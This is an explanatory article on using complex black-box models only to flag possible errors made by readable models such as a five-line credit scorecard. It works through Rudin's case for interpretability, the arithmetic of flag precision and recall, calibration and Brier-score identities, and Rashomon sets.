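# Opaque models as critics of interpretable models: when a black box should check decisions rather than make them

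## What does it mean to use an opaque model as a critic?

Lenders, hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate the risk that a borrower will default, a tumour is malignant, or a prisoner will reoffend after release. Some of these models are simple enough to fit on an index card. Others add up thousands of small calculations that nobody can follow from input to answer. Most of the debate about the two kinds is over which should be used to make the decision. Another option is to make the decision with the readable model and use the unreadable one only to identify where the readable model may be wrong.

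Suppose a 45-year-old woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's scorecard, which assigns points for five facts, gives her 12 points, and the bank refuses anyone with 10 or more. A second, far more complex model uses the same file and estimates her risk of default at 4 percent, well under the bank's limit of 10 percent. This model can mark the refusal as doubtful but cannot approve the loan. A loan officer then reviews the file and decides.

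In this example, the scorecard is the deployed model, and its output is the decision unless the critic flags it and a reviewer changes it. The complex model is the critic. It can flag a decision, or a group of decisions, as possibly wrong, but it cannot make or change one. The reviewer, here the loan officer, is the person or procedure that examines a flagged case and settles it.

### Interpretable and opaque models

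An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The applicant above is invented, but the scorecard exists. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, fitted it to public records on 150,000 borrowers, to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. This is the entire model, with the applicant's points beside it:

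| Fact | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | 0 (aged 45) |
| Share of revolving credit, such as credit cards, in use | 1 per 10 percent, at most 15 | 3 (30 percent) |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 | 1 (nine) |
| At least one real-estate loan | −1 | −1 (one) |
| Any earlier payment 30 or more days late | 9 | 9 (yes) |
| Total | | 12 |

A second table turns the total into a risk:

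| Total points | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 2.8% |
| 10–14 | 14.0% |
| 15–17 | 26.8% |
| 18–19 | 37.1% |
| 20 | 48.9% |
| 21–24 | 53.4% |
| 25 or more | 90.0% |

For a lender that accepts risks up to 10 percent, the line falls between 9 and 10 points. (Chi and Birbil suggest further review above that line. The bank in the example is stricter and refuses.)

Anyone can check the refusal by hand. Nine of the 12 points come from the late payment, and without it the applicant would have had 3 points and got the loan. She would also have got it, with exactly 9 points, if she had owed nothing on her credit cards. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason why banks have stayed with simple models, because customers have a right to know why a bank turned them down and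 a score that adds up separate effects is easy to break down into reasons. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces points cards to the criminologist Ernest Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict how they would fare on parole. It also notes that data and arithmetic are easier to check on a points card than in other kinds of model.

A reader can also see what the card leaves out. Chi and Birbil merged three counts of late payments (30–59 days, 60–89 days, 90 days or more) into a single yes or no, so one payment five weeks late carries the same nine-point penalty as several payments three months late. The card also omits income and the ratio of debt to income, which are in the original records. A critic trained on all the original columns could use them, which might explain an estimate of 4 percent. If the loan officer finds a single payment 35 days late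 and a comfortable income, the officer can approve the loan and write down a reason that the applicant or an auditor can read. If nothing in the file offsets the nine points, the refusal stands.

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose calculation is too complex for a person to follow. Gradient boosting, long the strongest standard method on tables of data, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One of the boosted models that Bücker and colleagues tested had 10,000 trees. A person can read any one of them but can't keep track of how all 10,000 combine.

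No sharp line divides opaque models from interpretable ones. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classes a model as a black box when even experts can no longer meaningfully inspect what it has learned, and treats the boundary as a spectrum of complexity. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that interpretability depends on the field, so no single definition works everywhere. For tabular data she favours short models, because people can handle only about seven things at once.

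Rudin also uses "black box" for a model that its owner keeps secret. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company released it. The critic, by contrast, is opaque because it is complex, and publishing a model of 10,000 trees would not help the applicant understand it.

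### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

A critic is worth consulting only if it is better than the deployed model at something, and "better" can mean several things. Accuracy is the share of decisions a model gets right at a given cut-off. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case, here a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 14 of every 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 14 percent will default.

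A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models* reports results for two readable models from a competition on loan data. Her team's model reached 73.8 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.806. IBM's had nearly the same accuracy, 71.8 percent, but an AUC of only 0.62. This can happen when a model outputs only yes or no, because everyone with the same output is then tied, and the model ranks people poorly even if its decisions are mostly correct.

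The cut-off matters most for a critic, because a second estimate can change the outcome only for applicants whom the two models put on opposite sides of it. Chi and Birbil point out that AUC does not account for the cut-off a lender uses, and that a model that is well calibrated overall can still be imprecise near it. A black box might have a higher AUC because it is better at separating terrible risks from bad ones, but this would produce no useful flags, since the scorecard already refuses all of these applicants.

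### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The case for keeping a readable model in charge draws heavily on Rudin's paper, which she first presented in 2018 and revised in 2019. She argues against a common compromise in which an institution lets a black box make decisions that can do serious harm, then builds a second, simpler model to explain what the black box did.

Her central objection is that the explanation does not fully match the black box. If it did, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and the institution could discard the black box. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is among them.

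Even when two models give the same outputs, they can reach them from different facts. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data. A simple model fitted to the scores can therefore use race even if COMPAS does not.

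Errors in a black box are also hard to trace, and an explanation adds a second model to troubleshoot. Rudin's view comes partly from her work on New York City's power grid, which used records going back to the nineteenth century. In an interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls that her black box recommended repairs that made no sense. Once she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose above that of any of the black boxes. The example shows that a readable model gives an expert a particular line to object to, but it is one project, described by the person who ran it, and does not prove that black boxes cannot be fixed.

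COMPAS is also prone to typing errors because it needs more than 130 entries per person. In her slides, Rudin assumes 137 entries, each with a 1 percent chance of being mistyped. The chance of at least one error on a form is then 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75 percent. For a card with five entries, it is about 5 percent, and the applicant can spot the mistake herself. Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

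Rudin also denies that black boxes are generally more accurate on tables with meaningful columns. She argues that many different models, which she calls the Rashomon set, often fit such data about equally well, and that some of them are simple. Where she is right, an opaque critic adds little.

Her objections apply most strongly to a black box that makes decisions. Some of the harm is smaller when the same model is used as a critic. A mistyped entry in the critic's data might cause a needless flag or prevent a useful one, but the critic has no power to refuse a loan. The bank also doesn't have to explain the critic's calculation to the applicant, as long as the decision is based on the card or on the reviewer's own reasons.

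In her paper, Rudin leaves open whether a black box may have a role short of making decisions. She allows such models a part in the search for knowledge, "for instance, to obtain baseline levels of performance", though not usually as the end product. In the AIhub interview, she goes further and accepts black boxes where a person can correct or verify the output afterwards, as with software that outlines organs in medical scans.

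A flag resembles that case because nothing changes until a person has reviewed it. But a radiologist can see whether an outline follows the edge of a liver, while a loan officer cannot see whether an applicant will repay. The outcome takes two years to learn, and it is never learned if the refusal stands. The officer can check whether the file contains grounds for the flag, which is a weaker test than checking whether the flag is correct.

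### Where the parts come from

The idea of using an opaque model as a critic draws on several fields. Rudin argues that the model making the decisions should be readable. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes a second machine that watches the first and calls in a person when the two disagree. The researchers ran a neural network beside Tesla's Autopilot, described it as an "observer and critic" of the primary system, and notified the driver when the two steering outputs differed by more than a set amount. When they tried the idea on image recognition, two networks disagreed on 23.3 percent of the images, and those images included 57.6 percent of the first network's mistakes. Disagreement can therefore help identify errors, at least where a right answer exists and a person can see it. However, both systems in that work are opaque, so the driver gets a warning without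 a readable reason from either.

Research on sending only doubtful cases to an expert includes "learning to reject", in which a model abstains on cases it is likely to get wrong, and "learning to defer", which also considers how good the expert is. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, build on both in a system that audits predictions and diverts some for review. The system can make two kinds of mistake, which they call "audit cost", a needless review of a correct prediction, and "audit risk", a wrong prediction that passes without review. Their warning signal comes from instability within a group of similar models, whereas using an opaque model as a critic relies on a stronger model from outside.

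Banks have long run challenger models beside the scorecard in use, and Bücker and colleagues compared several black boxes with a scorecard in this way. Writers on AI safety have proposed similar divisions of labour for far more powerful systems. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes "checks and balances" as one hope, with some AI systems critiquing and supervising others. AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* would have AI models compete to produce proposals and critiques while humans choose, with AI advice.

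### The two claims

The arrangement rests on two claims, one about reasons and one about knowledge. The first is that every decision still has a reason people can read. If the critic raises no flag, the reason is the points on the card. If it raises one, the reviewer either keeps that reason or writes down another. A lower score from the black box never counts as a reason. The main doubt is that reviewers may start following the flags routinely, so that the flags in effect determine the decisions and reviewers find the written reasons afterwards.

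The claim about knowledge is that a critic lets the bank use some of what the stronger model has learned. A bank that deploys only the five-line card loses any information about this applicant in the other columns, and the critic recovers some of it for cases where it might change the outcome. Banerjee and colleagues describe the main reason for doubt. Equally accurate models often give different answers for the same person, and models that agree can all be wrong. A flag may therefore reflect chance, and the absence of one may not be evidence that the decision is right.

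## How does the arrangement work, and how much can it gain?

The check can flag correct decisions and miss wrong ones. How often each happens depends on which cases each model gets wrong and on the procedure that turns differences between the models into flags.

### From the decision to the log

The deployed model runs first. In the loan example, the bank records the card's refusal before anyone looks at the critic's result, so that the log shows what the critic changed. The critic then scores the same file, and a fixed rule compares the two results and either raises a flag or does nothing. If there is a flag, the loan officer settles the case and writes down a reason. Finally, the bank logs both scores, the flag, the officer's decision and, two years later, whether the borrower repaid.

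The simplest rule is to flag a case whenever the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. This is crude because models often differ by small amounts, and even estimates of 9.9 and 10.1 percent would count as a dispute. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, two models put 73 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, so a rule that flagged every such difference would have sent nearly three-quarters of the files to review. The models differed most in the middle, where most applicants were.

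So the rule needs a minimum gap, and a practical way to set it is to start from how many reviews the institution can handle. Banerjee and colleagues did this for their auditing system. They capped the share of cases sent to a person at the model's own error rate plus 15 percentage points, and took the strictest setting that stayed under the cap. The errors that escaped review came to about 5 percent of all cases. For a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, their cap would allow reviews of a quarter of all cases, which would require many loan officers.

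The order of review also matters when time is short. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on applications for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Staff first check every AI flag, starting with the riskiest cases, and look only at the flagged item. For the same staff time, this generally leaves fewer payment errors uncorrected than working through all cases in order of risk, flagged or not. The saving depends on flags that point to a particular item, because an officer given only a number would have to search the whole file.

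The log is the weakest part of the procedure because many outcomes are never observed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender, but has known repayment outcomes for only 53,367 of them. Of the three models compared, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk among granted loans, but the highest when the paper extended the estimates to all applicants. Those estimates depend on a model of how rejected applicants would have behaved, but they show how a lender could choose the wrong critic by judging critics only on granted loans.

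Another gap is that reviewing only flagged decisions misses the errors the critic didn't flag. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a panel of models to choose 363 doubtful labels for people to review, and notes that the review could correct a label only where the panel had disputed it. A log of flagged cases therefore gives flag precision, the share of flagged decisions that are wrong, but not flag recall, the share of wrong decisions that the critic flags.

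*To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI checker on published AI papers, has to measure precision and recall separately. For precision, people examined 316 possible mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers. For recall, the researchers planted six mistakes in each of several copies and counted how many the checker found. A bank can similarly plant errors in test files, or it can review a random sample of unflagged decisions.

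### What the critic learns to predict

The most direct critic is a model trained on the same outcome as the deployed model. If a bank's scorecard predicts default, the critic also predicts default, but uses more input variables or a more flexible method. Comparing the two forecasts shows which cases to flag. The bank can revise the scorecard without retraining this critic.

Another possibility is to train the critic on the deployed model's mistakes. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) formalizes this by setting the target for each past case to 1 if the deployed model's prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. A set of gradient-boosted models learns to predict that target from the inputs, and the average of their predictions is the estimated probability of an error. *MetaErr* (2026) does something similar for neural networks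 that classify images. Its critic needs only the deployed model's predictions on data held out from training, without access to the deployed model's inner workings.

Evidently AI's *Can you build a machine learning model to monitor another model?* (2021), a blog post from a company that makes monitoring tools, argues that such a critic is usually pointless. A model errs either because the data contain too little signal, which leaves no pattern in the errors for a critic to learn, or because the model is too simple to use the signal. In the second case, the critic can learn something, but then the owner should use the same data to build a better model. The post allows an exception for a model that its users cannot retrain, for instance because regulations require it to stay unchanged.

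A scorecard that a bank deliberately keeps short is close to that exception. Its errors can have a pattern because five lines cannot capture everything in the data, a limit the bank accepted so that people could read the card. Whether this tradeoff was necessary is a question for research on interpretable models. *Why is the prediction wrong?* (2023) separates the two sources of error. It uses a strong boosted model to help identify cases that are mixed up in the data, then attributes any errors a simpler model still makes on the cleaned data to that model's own weakness. A critic can find only errors of this second kind.

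For a yes-or-no outcome, the outcome critic and the error critic would agree if data were unlimited. If the card predicts repayment, the chance that it is wrong is the chance of default. In lending the two critics differ, because an error critic trained on the bank's own records has no examples of wrong refusals to train on. An outcome critic can still make a forecast for the woman in the example, although it too must extrapolate from people the bank accepted.

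Critics can also write their objections in words. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examines a clinical risk model and has to list that model's problems in a form that a program can check. It can name a subgroup for which the risk estimate is wrong, and by how much. It can also name an input whose effect contradicts medical knowledge or jumps suddenly at a particular value. Such a critic might object to the loan card's single penalty for all late payments. An officer can read and check that objection, which nobody can do with a bare risk estimate of 4 percent.

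Readable criticism is not always correct, though. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) has a language model propose corrections to predictions on tabular data. Two human raters, neither an expert in the subject, scored 230 items, which averaged 4.1 out of 5 for readability and 3.6 for plausibility. The paper notes that this does not establish that the explanations are right. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) checked a language model's reviews against known errors. In its best set-up, where a fresh session reviewed the work, the model made about 4.5 findings per document, of which 1.4 were real errors. Precision was 31.5 percent and recall was 27.1 percent. In the set-up with a second review pass, precision was 21.0 percent, against 26.2 percent with one pass.

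### The arithmetic of flags

Take a task with a definite answer, such as whether a tumour is malignant, and suppose the system flags every case on which the two models disagree. Let *a* be the share of cases on which only the deployed model is wrong, *b* the share on which only the critic is wrong, and *j* the share on which both are. There are only two possible answers, so if both models are wrong they give the same one. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, and the flag rate is *a* + *b*. It follows that

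flag precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

flag recall = *a* / (*a* + *j*)

The deployed model's accuracy is 1 − *a* − *j*, and the critic's is 1 − *b* − *j*. The critic's lead in accuracy is therefore *a* − *b*. Write *g* for this gap and *f* for the flag rate. Adding *a* + *b* = *f* to *a* − *b* = *g* gives *a* = (*f* + *g*)/2, and dividing by *f* gives

flag precision = 1/2 + *g* / (2*f*)

An institution that knows the two models' accuracies and the number of disagreements can use this formula to calculate precision without checking any flags. The formula also shows why a modest lead in accuracy does not make the flags very reliable. If the critic is two points more accurate but disagrees often, precision stays near one half because the lead is small relative to the number of disagreements.

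Suppose there are 10,000 cases. The deployed model is right on 90 percent of them and the critic on 92 percent, and both are wrong on the same 600. The deployed model then makes 1,000 errors, 400 of which the critic doesn't make, and the critic makes 800, 200 of which the deployed model doesn't make. The system flags 600 cases, and the deployed model is wrong in 400 of them, so precision is 67 percent. The 600 shared errors are not flagged, so recall is 40 percent.

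What the flags are worth depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer gets a share *r* of the flagged cases right, final accuracy is

1 − *j* − (1 − *r*)(*a* + *b*)

A reviewer who is right on 80 percent of the 600 flagged cases gets 120 wrong. Adding the 600 shared errors gives 720 errors, or 92.8 percent accuracy. Always following the critic on flagged cases would give 92 percent, the critic's own accuracy. Even a perfect reviewer would reach only 94 percent, because the reviewer never sees the shared errors.

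This reviewer is right less often than either model, yet decisions made with the reviewer are more accurate than those of either model alone. That is possible because flagged cases are unusual. The deployed model is right on 90 percent of all cases but only a third of the flagged ones, while the critic is right on two thirds of the flagged ones. A reviewer therefore improves on the deployed model if right on more than one third of the flags, and on the critic if right on more than two thirds. Between those points, the bank or hospital would make better decisions, and save the reviewer's salary, by letting the critic overrule the deployed model.

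Overlap between the models' errors affects the result more than accuracy does. If the two models err independently, they share 10 percent of 8 percent of cases, which is 80 errors. Only the deployed model errs in another 920 cases, and only the critic errs in 720. The system therefore raises 1,640 flags. Precision is lower than before, at about 56 percent, but recall rises to 92 percent. The same reviewer would bring accuracy to 95.9 percent if they could do nearly three times as many reviews equally well.

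At the other extreme, the deployed model might also make all 800 of the critic's errors. All 200 flags would then be right, and a reviewer could only add errors. A reviewer who was right on 80 percent of the flags would bring accuracy to 91.6 percent, below that of the critic alone. High precision is a poor sign in this case because it means the critic makes no errors, beyond those it shares with the deployed model, for a reviewer to catch.

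The table compares these scenarios with two others in which the critic is no better than the deployed model. In every scenario, the deployed model is right on 90 percent of 10,000 cases, and the reviewer is right on 80 percent of flagged cases.

| Critic's accuracy | Shared errors | Flags | Flag precision | Flag recall | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 91.6% |
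| 92% | 600 | 600 | 67% | 40% | 92.8% |
| 92% | 80 (independent) | 1,640 | 56% | 92% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 600 | 800 | 50% | 40% | 92.4% |
| 88% | 600 | 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 92.0% |

When the two models are equally accurate, precision is exactly 50 percent, however much their errors overlap. A flag then shows that one model is wrong but not which one, so a reviewer who picks the right one more than half the time improves accuracy. Even the critic with 88 percent accuracy is useful to a reviewer who is right on more than 60 percent of its flags. An opaque model can therefore help as a critic without being more accurate than the model it checks, provided the two make different errors and the reviewer is competent. How much real models' errors overlap and how real reviewers behave are empirical questions.

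### When the answer is a probability

The loan example doesn't fit this arithmetic neatly, because a refusal can be correct even if the applicant would have repaid. The bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10 percent, although about 86 of every 100 people with a 14 percent risk would repay. The refusal is a mistake if the applicant's true risk was below the limit, which a single outcome can't show.

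Suppose the officer approves the loan and the woman defaults. The critic's forecast of 4 percent could still be right, since it implies that about four in 100 such borrowers will default. But a default is 3.5 times as likely under the card's forecast of 14 percent, so it is some evidence for the card's forecast. A repayment would be only weak evidence for the critic's, because its probability is 96 percent under the critic's forecast and 86 percent under the card's.

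*Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, a paper on deaths after hip-fracture surgery, compares risk calculators on 20 patients. For one patient, who died, machine learning predicted high risk and logistic regression predicted low risk. The paper concludes that machine learning identified this patient accurately and logistic regression did not. But one death doesn't show which prediction was better. The paper's high-risk band starts at 8 percent, so most patients near the bottom of it survive, and a few patients in the low-risk band die.

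A disagreement between the two models can be tested on a group of people but not on one person. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) starts from the premise that individual probabilities are unknowable. A world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain produces the same kind of record as one in which coin tosses fixed the rainy days in advance. Averages, however, can be measured. If the card gives each of 1,000 applicants a 14 percent chance of default and the critic gives each 4 percent, the card predicts 140 defaults and the critic 40, and the true number cannot be close to both. If 45 default, the card is wrong about this group. If 90 do, both models are wrong by the same amount.

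Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure. It collects the cases on which two models differ by more than a set amount, splits them by which model's forecast is higher, and compares each model's average forecast in each group with the group's actual rate. If the disagreement is large enough, at least one model must fail this comparison in at least one group. Shifting that model's forecasts for the group by the gap between its average and the actual rate lowers its squared error, and the process repeats until the models nearly agree. For the few people on whom the models still differ, they suggest using a panel of experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt.

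*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on data that included COMPAS records and German credit files. It always finished within seven rounds. Squared error fell, and the disagreement usually dropped to zero. These data included an outcome for every person. The 1,000 applicants above are all refusals, so the bank has no outcomes for them and can run the test only if it approves some.

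Squared error also gives a measure of how much a critic could add overall. For each case, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and square it. The average over all cases is the squared error, or Brier score. Call the deployed model's forecast *d*, the critic's *c* and the outcome *y*. If the critic is calibrated given both forecasts, then

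average of (*d* − *y*)² − average of (*c* − *y*)² = average of (*d* − *c*)²

The gain from replacing the deployed forecast with the critic's equals the mean squared difference between them. "Calibrated given both" means that among cases with the same pair of forecasts, the outcome occurs as often as the critic predicts. For example, among people with a forecast of 14 percent from the card and 4 percent from the critic, 4 percent default.

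The identity follows from writing *d* − *y* as (*d* − *c*) + (*c* − *y*) and squaring it, which gives (*d* − *c*)² + 2(*d* − *c*)(*c* − *y*) + (*c* − *y*)². Among cases with the same pair of forecasts, *d* − *c* is constant and *c* − *y* averages zero, so the middle term averages zero and the other two terms give the identity. For the people at 14 and 4 percent, the card's average squared error is 0.0484 and the critic's is 0.0384, a difference of 0.01, or 0.10 squared.

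The critic's remaining squared error of 0.0384 comes from uncertainty in the outcomes, not from a flaw in the critic. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves that even the true probabilities have a squared error above zero unless every outcome is certain. *Calibeating* (2022) separates squared error into calibration, the gap between forecasts and observed rates, and refinement, the variation in outcomes among cases with the same forecast. If the card and the critic are both calibrated, the whole gain comes from refinement. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split to every scoring rule under which an honest probability gets the best expected score.

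*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) proves the same identity, apart from a factor of four, under a condition that is easier to picture. Both models are calibrated, and within each group that the deployed model scores alike, the critic's forecasts average to that score. Suppose the card scores 1,000 people at 14 percent. The critic might put 600 of them at 4 percent and 400 at 29 percent, which still averages 14 percent. The gain in squared error is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.0225, or 0.015.

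More than half of that gain (0.009 of the 0.015) comes from the 400 people at 29 percent and is useless to the bank, which already refuses them. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the forecast with more information overall is worse for a lender. It identifies some applicants who are certain to default but gives everyone else a two-thirds chance of repaying. A lender who requires a 70 percent chance can't approve anyone using that forecast, but could approve 40 percent of applicants using a less informative one that gives them a 75 percent chance.

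The right-hand side of the identity needs no outcomes, so a bank could calculate it on the day the applications arrive. But the result can mislead, because a badly calibrated critic also differs from the card and would appear to offer a large gain. In the group where the card forecasts 14 percent and the critic 4 percent, a true rate of 9 percent would make the two forecasts equally bad, and there would be no gain. If the true rate is higher than 9 percent, the card's forecast is better.

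Checking the condition does need outcomes, possibly a great many. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and tested whether the data would confirm it. Five bands for each of two forecasters give 25 combinations, some of which hardly ever occur. The forecaster passed in only 11 percent of the trials with 10,000 cases and in 85 percent with a million. The test is strict because every combination has to pass, however few cases it contains. A bank could test only the combinations that raise flags, but it would still need hundreds of outcomes in each.

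### Disagreement as an error signal

The closest test of the idea on medical records used data from patients with implanted heart pumps. *Using machine learning to improve risk prediction* compares a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of risk factors, with a machine-learning model. The two models disagreed about the risk of death within 90 days for 1,347 of 4,030 patients. The slope of the regression's calibration curve, which is 1 when differences between patients' forecasts match real differences in risk, was 0.925 where the models agreed and 0.165 where they disagreed. When the models disagreed, then, differences between the regression's forecasts reflected very little real difference in risk.

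The machine-learning model still had a slope of 0.990 on the disputed patients, although on average it overestimated their deaths by more than the regression did. Disagreement between the models thus identified a group, about a third of all patients, for whom the simpler model was unreliable. The study had no reviewer to settle those cases, and a hospital would struggle to review one patient in three.

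A critic also has to outperform the simpler method of sending the deployed model's borderline cases to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two thresholds according to the review load and automates decisions on cases that fall outside them. The woman in the example, at 14 percent with a limit of 10, might well fall between the thresholds, and then the bank would not need a critic to find her. A critic is worth adding for errors that the deployed model makes with confidence, such as refusing an applicant at 49 percent risk who should have been approved.

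Most of the recent work on this comparison uses language models. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the answer was under a second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this measure predicted wrong answers with a mean AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In one pairing, the first model's uncertainty was no better than chance, at 0.50, while the second model's measure reached 0.90. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, also found that disagreement between models catches errors that a single model confidently repeats. The advantage was smaller on two sets of mathematics problems in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*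 (2026), where disagreement scored 0.77 and 0.85 and the model's own uncertainty scored 0.72 and 0.82.

These results fit the arithmetic, in which it matters more that the two models make different errors than that the second is more accurate. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no relation between the second model's lead in accuracy and the quality of the signal, and some of the best pairs were models of the same size from different families. On open-ended trivia questions, however, a stronger second model helped. When the two models had nearly the same accuracy and apparently the same gaps in knowledge, the AUC fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.85.

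Near-copies make poor critics for the same reason. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares a small language model with a more coarsely rounded copy of itself. Their disagreement was about as informative as the model's own uncertainty, and not measurably more so, though the uncertainty requires no extra computation. In *Wrong Together* (2026), language models simulate people's answers to questions. Disagreement among the models predicted errors in estimated differences with an AUC of 0.87. It was much worse at predicting errors in absolute levels, and 58 percent of the variance in error was common to all the models, whose shared biases produce no disagreement.

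*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), on automated triage, therefore adds a separate flag for cases that both models call normal with high uncertainty. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the signal as asymmetric because disagreement is a strong reason to look at a case, while agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. In the 10,000-case example, 67 percent of the flagged decisions are wrong. Of the 9,400 unflagged decisions, 6.4 percent are wrong, compared with 10 percent of all decisions before the critic was consulted. If the two models' errors were independent, about 1 percent of the unflagged decisions would be wrong.

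## When can an interpretable model match an opaque one?

A critic is most useful when the interpretable model has missed something, and Rudin doubts that this happens often on tabular data. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He still believed that an accurate model usually has to be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the Rashomon effect undercuts this belief, because when many models fit a dataset well, some of them are probably simple.

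### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turn the effect into two quantities. Let *F* be a class of models, *L*(*f*) the share of cases in the data that model *f* gets wrong, and θ a tolerance that the analyst chooses. Then

Rashomon set = all *f* in *F* with *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best model in *F*) + θ

Rashomon ratio = number of models in the Rashomon set / number of models in *F*

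For a class with infinitely many models, volumes replace the counts.

Suppose a bank has complete records on 100 past borrowers and knows two facts about each: whether they ever paid late, and whether they use much of their card limit.

| Group | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, high card use | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Late payment, low card use | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| No late payment, high card use | 20 | 8 | 12 |
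| No late payment, low card use | 40 | 4 | 36 |

A rule accepts or refuses each of the four groups, so the class contains 2⁴ = 16 rules. An error is a refusal of someone who repaid or an approval of someone who defaulted. These are the five best rules:

| Rule | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|
| Refuse if late payment and high card use | 27 |
| Refuse if late payment | 29 |
| Refuse if high card use | 31 |
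| Refuse if either | 33 |
| Accept everyone | 35 |

The other eleven rules make at least 37 errors each. With a tolerance of five points, the Rashomon set contains the top three rules, and the ratio is 3/16, or 19 percent. Two of those three rules use only one fact. With a tolerance of one point, the set contains only the best rule, which is not a one-fact rule, and the ratio falls to 6 percent.

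Whether two models count as "equally good" therefore depends on the tolerance. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the critic was two points better than the deployed model. A five-point tolerance would put both models in the same Rashomon set, even though a reviewer using the critic's flags cut errors from 1,000 to 720.

### From many good models to a simple one

The theory of Semenova and colleagues concerns a complex class of models that contains a simpler one. For example, boosted trees include single trees, and linear models with any weights include points cards, which use a few whole-number weights.

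They begin by assuming that some simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one. More exactly, its true error, the share of mistakes it would make on the whole population, is within γ of the lowest true error in the complex class, *L*₂. Nobody has to know which model it is. If there are *N* simple models and *n* records, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

*L*₂ − √((ln *N* + ln(2/ε)) / 2*n*) ≤ training error of the best simple model ≤ *L*₂ + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*n*)

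The upper limit holds because the unknown simple model will do about as well on the sample as in the population, and the simple model with the fewest training errors will do at least as well on the sample. With 10,000 records, 100,000 simple models and ε at 1 percent, the training error of the latter model lies between 2.9 points below *L*₂ and γ plus 1.5 points above it. An analyst who searches only the simple class would therefore lose little accuracy.

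To see when such a simple model exists, suppose the simple models are a random sample from the complex class, whose Rashomon ratio is *r*. The chance that all *N* of them fall outside the Rashomon set is about (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053 percent is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 percent probability. Semenova and colleagues call this random draw artificial, since nobody picks simple models that way.

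A more realistic version of the argument doesn't rely on chance. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, and that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its loss. If several good complex models are all more than 2δ apart, balls of radius δ around them cannot overlap, so each ball contains a different simple model. If the Rashomon set has room for 50 such balls, it contains at least 50 simple models.

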